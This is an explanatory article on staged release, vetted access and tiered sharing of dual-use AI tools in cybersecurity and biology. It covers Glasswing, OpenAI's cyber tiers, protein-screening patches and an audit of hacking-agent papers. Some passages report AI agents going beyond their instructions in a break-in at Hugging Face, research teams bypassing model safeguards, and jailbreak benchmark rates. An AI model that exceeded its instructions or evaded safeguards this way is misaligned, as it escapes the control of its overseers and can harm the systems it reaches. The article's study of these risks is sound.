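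Cal.com also found that different AI scanners reported different flaws, so it could never be sure it had found them all. It released a separate version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, and hopes to return to open source one day. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* includes Cal.com's quotation from the head of a security firm, who estimates that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit, but the quotation includes no supporting data.

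Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, replied that defenders can run the same scans. Its staff use an AI model to examine the code piece by piece, then use an agent to prove each suspected flaw by writing a test that fails on a working copy. One monthly release fixed 50 security problems found this way. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or roughly $50 on a subscription, whereas Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans the year before.

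This shows that scanning is affordable, but Cal.com can scan its own code whether or not it is public. By closing the code, it loses the help of outsiders. Discourse has received security patches from hundreds of outside developers. Closing the code makes sense only if it hinders attackers enough to outweigh the loss of that help, and neither company offers figures for this.

Security may be turning into a spending contest. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, noted that Mythos did better in British government tests the more the testers spent on running it. In a passage quoted by Willison, Breunig argues that defenders therefore have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. Keeping code closed could make each flaw more expensive for an attacker to find, but opening it could let more people share the cost of defending it.

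Critics also doubt that closing the code hides much. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) describes an AI model that worked out the logic of a 1986 program from its machine code and found a bug. But Cal.com runs most of its software on its own servers, so attackers may never get the machine code. Discourse makes a more relevant objection, that attackers can study the parts that a web application sends to every browser and probe the rest from outside.

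Copies made before code is withheld also remain a problem. NHS England, which runs England's health service, told staff to make all code private by default from 11 May 2026, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). In *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), Terence Eden objected that others had already copied the code. Eden also helped to back up every NHS repository. The objection is weaker for Cal.com, which had rewritten its login and data-handling systems since the public version.

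To other critics, those rewrites suggested that the company was already moving away from open source. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* notes that Cal.diy lacks team features and directs businesses to the paid product, and raises the possibility that AI was a "scapegoat". Discourse doesn't accuse Cal.com of bad faith but suspects commercial reasons, such as competitors copying the code or investors asking why the company gives it away. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Discourse itself has a business interest in open source. A commercial motive also wouldn't make the security argument wrong.

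InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) gives Cal.com's position some support. It reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to install a fix. But Madhavapeddy proposes releasing fixes faster. The British guidance similarly finds that public source code gives attackers a modest advantage but that unrepaired weaknesses matter more. It recommends keeping code open by default.

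### A tool that mostly helps defenders

Suppose the university team limits its flaw-finding agent to reading a project's code, marking likely mistakes and drafting fixes, so that it no longer writes inputs that crash programs. An attacker could still use its output to decide where to look for flaws, but the tool would mainly help maintainers.

The case for withholding this tool is weak. Although its release could not be undone, the benefit would also be permanent. The tool has no important safeguards that users could remove, and maintainers can fix the problems it finds. Vetting applicants would exclude volunteers who never get round to applying.

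Suppose publishing the tool would prevent 200 break-ins a year and enable 5, while giving it only to vetted users would prevent 20 and enable 1. Publishing would then result in 176 fewer break-ins a year than restricting it. At $100,000 each, that is worth $17.6 million. A catastrophe costing $200 billion would cancel this benefit if publishing raised its yearly chance by about 1 in 11,000.

So even a tool with great defensive value could fail the test if there were a believable route to such a catastrophe. Such a route is hard to describe for this tool, because an attacker would still have to do most of the work. A tool in another field might be different. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that people could repurpose ordinary drug-discovery software to help design chemical weapons. "Small misuse potential" must therefore describe the worst realistic misuse as well as the typical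 one.

The British guidance requires anyone who wants to keep code closed to write down who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm would realistically follow, and someone has to reapprove the exception periodically. The guidance is about government software, but the flaw-finding team could use the same test. The team should also try attaching an attack-writing program to its tool, since the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* allows full release of a model only if modified versions would be acceptable too. If the combination is no better at breaking into systems than the agents already online, the team has little reason to withhold the tool.

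## The case for staged release and vetted users

A team that worries about misuse can release a system gradually, or only to some people, instead of publishing it outright or keeping it secret for good. The reasoning is simplest for tools that find software flaws. Defenders who get such a tool some months before attackers have anything comparable can repair flaws that attackers would have exploited later, which protects anyone who installs the fixes.

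Suppose the university team's agent can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and other people will have an equally good agent in nine months. If early users find all 1,000 but repair only 300, attackers will still have 700 to exploit. If early users repair 800, attackers will have the other 200, and can still use the repaired flaws against machines that haven't been updated. A long delay achieves little if the software's maintainers aren't among the early users or can't keep up with the repairs.

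Vetting users also helps developers distinguish honest requests from dishonest ones that look the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone planning to break in. Filtering on the request alone will block some honest users or help some dishonest ones, and knowing who is asking can reduce these errors.

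### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text convincingly enough to worry OpenAI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it "very clear" that the technology could serve disinformation or propaganda once it matured, perhaps within a year or two, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defence think tank. The company had trained the model in four sizes and released the smallest first. The online essay *Staged release* quotes the schedule from OpenAI's own report:

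| 2019 | Size (numbers learned in training) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts written by all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

The sample texts are the clearest example of how a delay can help. They included output from the two model sizes that OpenAI was still withholding, so other people could practise recognising that text, or train software to recognise it, before the models were released.

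Meanwhile, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and let a few research groups study the larger versions early. When it published the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full-size GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. For the last two months of OpenAI's staged release, anyone could therefore get a version of the model it was withholding.

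It's hard to tell from the lack of misuse whether staging worked. The delay might have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 might never have been very dangerous. Many researchers at the time believed it wasn't very dangerous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. RUSI thinks that AI companies have long had both a sincere concern about catastrophe and a wish to impress investors.

*Staged release* raises a different doubt, that there is little need to introduce new models gradually if each is only slightly better than those already available. Staging would also be unnecessary if developers tested their models well beforehand and reliably blocked misuse, though according to the essay, no laboratory seemed to do all of this very well. On this view, staging mainly protects against bad testing, and it becomes more important once a small advance could enable a catastrophe.

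### Structured access

GPT-2's release still ended with anyone able to download a copy. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers instead keep risky systems on their own servers and let people use them only remotely, for example through an API. If a developer has misjudged the danger, it can tighten the rules after release.

The drawback of structured access is that the developer mediates every use, including use by its critics. For example, Longpre and colleagues described researchers who lost their accounts while testing commercial models.

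Anthropic introduced a stricter form of controlled access in August 2026. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore submit code they own and get back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an attack. Other security companies are building the model into their products in the same way.

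The university team could copy this design by running the agent on its own servers, accepting code only from people who maintain it, and returning a patch instead of the input that crashes the program. But anyone can copy an open-source project and submit it as their own, and a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from its patch. The team would also have to pay for computing and someone to check applicants, possibly for years after the research grant has ended.

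### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started the best-known programme for vetted users on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

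At launch, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

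Early on, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the model's help, and Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, according to R&D World (2026). Roughly 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Most of these figures count flaws found rather than flaws fixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so a backlog of known but unrepaired flaws was a serious weakness in the plan.

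In that June announcement Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where compromised code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access too, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

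A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed risky questions about security and biology to a weaker model. It offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by holding back the larger sizes, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the versions current in December 2026, are the same underlying model. Vetted users have fewer requests blocked. The arrangement therefore depends on the public version's safeguards holding up against people who try to get round them.

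Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security workers have been able to apply for since October. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing working attacks | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
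| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | A track record in security testing, stricter account security, background checks on staff | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team level doesn't allow |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

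Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to let it keep records of their use, except for some organisations that already had an exemption. The records matter because an identity check can't show what a person will do after approval, or whether somebody will steal the account. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and other plainly criminal uses at all levels.

### OpenAI's programmes

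OpenAI began earlier and admitted more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with $10 million in credits and an invitation-only level for researchers who needed a more permissive model. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI added levels that gave users more access as they verified more about themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and intended work. Its help page says that it also considers their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" and that approval isn't automatic.

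| 2026 | Restricted model | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Users approved for the highest level |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, as a limited preview |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations in the Daybreak Red tier |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | At first, selected Daybreak Red customers |

Most approved users got the ordinary model with fewer interruptions, rather than one of these models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that in May this access covered work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches, while safeguards still blocked password theft and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI had trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

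Access tiers can differ greatly in what they allow. In August OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5 percent of requests for advanced attack techniques, compared with 2.0 percent for the same model in the Blue tier and 95.0 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier. Blue approval therefore adds almost no access for such requests, while a user wrongly approved for Red can get help with nearly all of them.

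GPT-6 Cyber makes each approval more consequential. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model turned 948 known Linux vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI rated its computer security abilities "Critical", one level above High. OpenAI intends to make it available to all Red customers.

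Some of the work has reached ordinary users of software. Patch the Planet, through which OpenAI pays security experts to help open-source maintainers, had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Some issues may be duplicates or false alarms, so the gap between 1,885 issues and 458 accepted patches isn't simply a backlog. The number of accepted patches is a better measure of protection than the number of flaws found.

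Vetting users doesn't help if the system itself goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk as well as the risk of misuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, though the company says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not among the models involved. OpenAI advises customers to run models with reduced safeguards in isolated environments and to review their actions, but customers might not follow this advice.

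Both companies also restrict models for biology. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in April 2026 and limited access because of biosecurity concerns. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists through a separate verification programme. Early access gives less protection in biology because, as Amodei said, biological defences can take years.

### The US government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and a classified test of hacking ability determines which models it covers. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, according to SecurityBrief UK.

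Ten days later the government went much further with the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. Its ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own employees. Parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, reportedly lost access to Mythos 5.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100. The Commerce Department disclosed neither the number nor its selection criteria, GovConWire reported. It was also unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate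 more closely, MeriTalk reported.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. The US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By August, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that screened requests about security, and vetted defenders could have those safeguards removed.

The government has a reasonable claim to be involved, since it may know about threats that a company doesn't, and a company has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe enough to sell. But the government's intervention in June took a defensive tool away from defenders, including some of its own.

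### Who gets to choose

The main objection to staged release and vetting is that a few companies and officials now decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, so early access may have helped them against smaller rivals as well as against attackers. The AI companies also profit, because they can sell a dangerous model to selected customers.

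RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but objects to the lack of accountability. It asks who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. It contrasts the classified American test with European law, which sets out publicly when the EU's AI Office may demand access to a model. It also worries that without a common standard each company has to negotiate with Washington alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the company offers and to whom.

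The June directive showed other countries that they could suddenly lose access to American models. RUSI expects such episodes to push governments to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If that happens, restricting American models would weaken American control over who uses powerful AI.

Both companies reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says defensive capabilities should not be concentrated "in the hands of a few", and lists partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source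 maintainers.

The criteria have also become clearer, at least at Anthropic. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Independent researchers can't get this level of access, however skilled they are.

Staged release can also protect organisations that never apply for access. When Mozilla uses Mythos to repair Firefox, everyone who updates Firefox is safer. If a developer can admit only 200 organisations, it makes sense to choose those whose software the most people depend on. This doesn't help a small hospital with software that a contractor wrote for it years ago, or with machines that nobody updates. Products that return only patches could help with the contractor's code, if the hospital can afford them and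 has someone who can install the fixes.

The replies address the complaint about exclusion better than the complaint about power. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the best home for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. If such a body also chose the users, commercial interests would influence the decision less. But a hospital in France would still lose access if the US government ordered an American company to cut it off.

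## Tiered access to research code, and how often researchers use it

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet their users while keeping the models on their own servers. Researchers who want others to reproduce their work usually have to hand over the files, and they can't see what happens to them afterward. Tiered access to research code therefore depends mostly on vetting people beforehand and on the agreements they sign. The most complete example so far comes from biology.

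### The Paraphrase Project

Several companies make DNA to order. They first use screening software to compare the customer's sequence with known dangerous ones, such as genes for toxins. AI tools for designing proteins can undermine this check by "paraphrasing" a toxin, Microsoft's term for rewriting it so that its sequence looks different while the protein may still work.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described the problem in a technical report in October 2023, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website. According to heise's *Study*, a larger team then used open-source AI software to design more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. The systems reliably recognised the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

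The team treated the weakness like a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers could use before anyone has a fix. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes working confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They developed patches for the screening software, and companies around the world have since adopted them. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists contributors from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, the research organisations Battelle and RTX BBN, the screening company Aclid, the University of Birmingham, and the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

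Coordinated disclosure suited this problem unusually well because the makers of the separate screening software could patch it, even though nobody could take back the open-source design tools.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that the patched screening tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to still work, though a particular company's software may do better or worse. Microsoft dates this preprint to December 2024, so the general weakness was public ten months before *Science* published the final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), on 2 October 2025. The team still restricts the detailed data and the code.

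Other scientists had doubts about the study. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig told heise that the team had only predicted which variants were dangerous, and that making dangerous proteins still takes a lot of expertise. Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University objected to the impression that scientists had ignored the subject, saying they had been working on it for two to three years.

Later work answers part of Schoeder's objection. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggesting that the AI tools tested may be unable to produce proteins that both work and get past the patched software. They also gave the four patched systems a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But they expect this kind of screening to become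 less effective as design tools get better, so the patches are a temporary fix that leaves time to develop another method.

### How IBBIS handles requests

Before publishing in *Science*, the team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to disclose. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted the team to disclose less. The team published the paper and gave the restricted data and code to IBBIS to look after.

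Anyone who wants these files has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to the material they receive and includes a promise not to disclose it.

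The scheme allows for declassification when the risk has fallen. If IBBIS can no longer run it, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay permanently for storing and distributing the material and running the scheme, an idea it took from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Tiered access is much better for auditors than a paper with no data, because an approved researcher can rerun the analysis. But the promise of non-disclosure could make it hard to publish a detailed criticism. An IBBIS staff member also co-wrote the study, so IBBIS isn't fully independent when it decides who may check the result. Microsoft described the scheme as it was starting, so its description doesn't show how quickly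 the committee works or whether it turns away people it should admit. Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for the data from their 2026 study.

### Four risk levels for biological tools

Carter and Butchello propose rules that could apply to any AI tool trained on biological data. Their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), published in January 2026, draws on interviews with developers, funders and other experts. Its conditions depend on how dangerous the tool is and whether users download it or only send it requests.

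| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full tool | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation |
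| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation and a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

To check an affiliation, the developer might only need to look at an institutional email address. If someone also has to give a reason, the developer might make a video call or ask for official identification, and look for publications or other links to science. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents and contact a colleague who knows about the plans. People who download a level 2 tool could share it only with other legitimate users, and those who download a level 3 or 4 tool couldn't share it at all.

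Hosted access has easier conditions because the host keeps control of the tool. It can also help scientists who don't have the computers or skill to run the tool themselves. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version on its servers, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. Carter and Butchello note that companies may have commercial as well as safety reasons for such rules.

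The framework's weakest part is the choice of risk level. Carter and Butchello would raise the level if a tool learned from new experimental data, could produce designs unlike anything known, or worked across many organisms. They admit there is no established way to weigh these factors, and the developers they interviewed had mostly decided case by case with little guidance. A developer who wants to publish could therefore easily convince itself that its tool belongs in level 1.

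Affiliation checks also favour researchers at well-known, well-funded institutions, especially over those in poorer countries. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria to allow for this, and one thought a person should assess what applicants submit, rather than automated checks. One interviewee pointed out that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear their research interests could cost them funding or lead to intimidation.

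### Restricting the data instead

Another proposal restricts the data that people could use to train a dangerous model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that biological models are worse at tasks involving viruses when developers leave certain viral data out of training. When some of the same researchers trained one such model further on the missing kind of data, it improved. Leaving data out of a published model may achieve little if anyone can download that data and train the model on it.

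They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Properties that let animal viruses spread, survive or escape detection | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Properties that make viruses dangerous to people | Approval of the particular use, in a secure environment |
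| BDL-4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England. An environment for training AI models would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to take away the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data.

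The rules would cover only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and to fund a shared secure platform. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The deadline and appeals respond to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committees can take months over requests for human genetic data and their refusals are hard to challenge. During a serious outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it.

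If this worked, it could make publishing research software less risky, because people who downloaded a model would find it harder to get the data that could make it dangerous. But it assumes that models need particular kinds of laboratory data to learn the most worrying abilities, which Bloomfield and colleagues say needs more testing. Some models already make useful predictions without such data. Jaime Yassif of NTI also considers it an open question how much data a scheme would have to cover to be effective. Existing public data would stay public, so the protection would build up only as new data became much better than old. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a *Science* article that makes a similar proposal, recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

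### Careers and costs

Academics have career reasons not to use tiered access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says it took years to persuade these committees to value open-source software alongside publications. They now reward code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face, but most still wouldn't count a managed-access release as a comparable contribution. A researcher without a permanent job could therefore lose a line on their CV by choosing managed access.

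Most scientific journals and many funders also require researchers to make their data and tools openly available. Several of the developers Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with publishers about what they could hold back. *Science*'s agreement with the Paraphrase team helps because promotion committees certainly count a paper in *Science*, but it would help more if ordinary journals made similar agreements.

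The other problem is that gating code costs money. A lab needs someone to check applicants and perhaps a lawyer to write the agreements, and if it hosts the tool, it also pays for computing. One small organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies, with a tool and data much like those of the Paraphrase Project, expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly legal fees on user agreements and export controls. American national laboratories were confident they could manage, but a university group whose students leave every few years may struggle even to keep answering requests.

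Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. This would cover much of the cost, and a platform could also take over the checking. Until such platforms exist, the Paraphrase Project is a poor guide to what a typical lab can do, because few labs have a sponsor that will endow an archive.

### A benchmark that keeps its attacks private

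An evaluation harness can raise the same questions as a biological tool. In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published results from a test of how well language models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts about eleven kinds of harm, first in their original form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11 percent to 19 percent.

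| | Public | For authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The broad categories and the method of selection | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| Scoring | The scoring rules and measured error rates | The AI models that judge answers, their instructions and thresholds |
| Results | An overall grade for each model, and pooled results for each kind of harm and attack | Each model's results for each kind of harm and attack, with the full answers and human ratings |

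Maple and colleagues wanted to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training their models on the test. The second reason seems stronger. MLCommons took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find many of them elsewhere, though not as a tested collection. But if developers had the exact prompts, they could improve their scores without making their models safer. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to publish them so that others can reproduce the results.

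MLCommons had a different reason for withholding each model's detailed results. They weren't accurate enough, because the automated judge made more mistakes than the team wanted and there were only 24 original prompts for each kind of harm. MLCommons plans to publish the results once it can give proper margins of error. Even on a subject as sensitive as child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts had advised that each model's results would be useful to organisations working against it.

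Anyone who doubts the published figures has to ask MLCommons for access. Maple and colleagues promise controlled access to auditors and trusted researchers, but an MLCommons member organisation carried out the review they report so far. A member's review is useful for finding mistakes in the attack code, but it is weaker evidence of independence than a review by someone MLCommons didn't choose.

### What 54 papers on hacking agents did

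Researchers who build AI agents for breaking into computers rarely restrict them in these ways. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced and tested such an agent. They found 35 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19 more, mostly preprints, among works that cited two early papers in the field.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
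|---|---|---|
| The code was public | 21 | 39% |
| The code wasn't public, but the paper included attack prompts | 6 | 11% |
| The team withheld the code or gated access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about release | 23 | 43% |

At most four papers used gated access, because Happe and Cito put gating and outright withholding in the same category. All four papers in that category were among the 19 found through citations. None of the 35 found through Scopus reported restricting its code for security.

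Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 percent) acknowledged that their agent was dual-use, and 19 of these gave a concrete example of misuse or its effects. But only eight (15 percent) of the 54 reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of mitigation: reporting flaws or ways round a model's safeguards to the companies responsible, restricting access to the agent, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. In four of the eight papers, the mitigation was restricting access.

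Researchers took more care over their own experiments. In 49 papers (91 percent), they described precautions such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its actions. These precautions prevent accidents in the lab but don't stop outsiders from misusing the agent. Nine teams bypassed the safeguards of the language models they used, and none mentioned telling the company that provided the model.

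The gap between recognising danger and acting on it depends on what counts as acting. If general advice such as "keep systems updated" counts, the number of papers that offered a mitigation rises from eight to 17. Happe and Cito also made the most generous count they could, assuming that all researchers who said nothing about release had withheld their code to prevent misuse, and that all who protected their lab had recognised the danger. On that count, researchers recognised the danger in 52 papers and acted on it in 38.

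Happe scored all the papers on eleven questions, using a written codebook, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then scored the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. These checks make simple errors less likely, but many of the categories still require judgement.

The audit also measures only what people wrote in their papers. A team may have withheld its code for safety without saying so, or released it after the paper came out. The 23 papers that don't mention code availability could therefore change the results considerably. If the code for all of them were public, 81 percent of the agents would be public, while if it were all kept private for safety, half of the teams would have restricted their code.

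The sample leaves out benchmarks and programs that only write attack code, so it excludes work such as *ExploitBench*. Happe and Cito also work in the field they audited, and their 2023 paper is one of the two early papers from which they traced the citations. They probably understand these agents better than most outsiders, but an independent team might set some of the boundaries differently.

The audit didn't measure marginal risk, so a paper without a mitigation isn't necessarily irresponsible. The teams that published code or prompts didn't seem more careless than the others. They recognised dual use in 19 of their 27 papers, compared with 12 of 27 for the other teams, and they offered defenders advice more often.

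Part of the explanation is the tradition of publishing attack tools in computer security. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that a developer should withhold a tool if it makes attacks easier by significantly more than it helps defence, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the hacker community's ethos of full disclosure. Security researchers have also seen restrictions hinder their ordinary work. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added controls on intrusion software that hampered activities such as sharing information about flaws across borders. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to apply the controls as written and negotiators narrowed them.

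Happe and colleagues would let review boards assess how far a dangerous system might spread before anyone publishes it, as happens with some biological research. They also point out that using a ready-made AI model costs far less than running a biological laboratory. A company that receives a DNA order can check the customer before a design becomes something harmful, but there is no equivalent check for a hacking agent. Restricting the code itself therefore matters more in computer security than in biology, yet the researchers in the audit seldom did it.

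### What security conferences require

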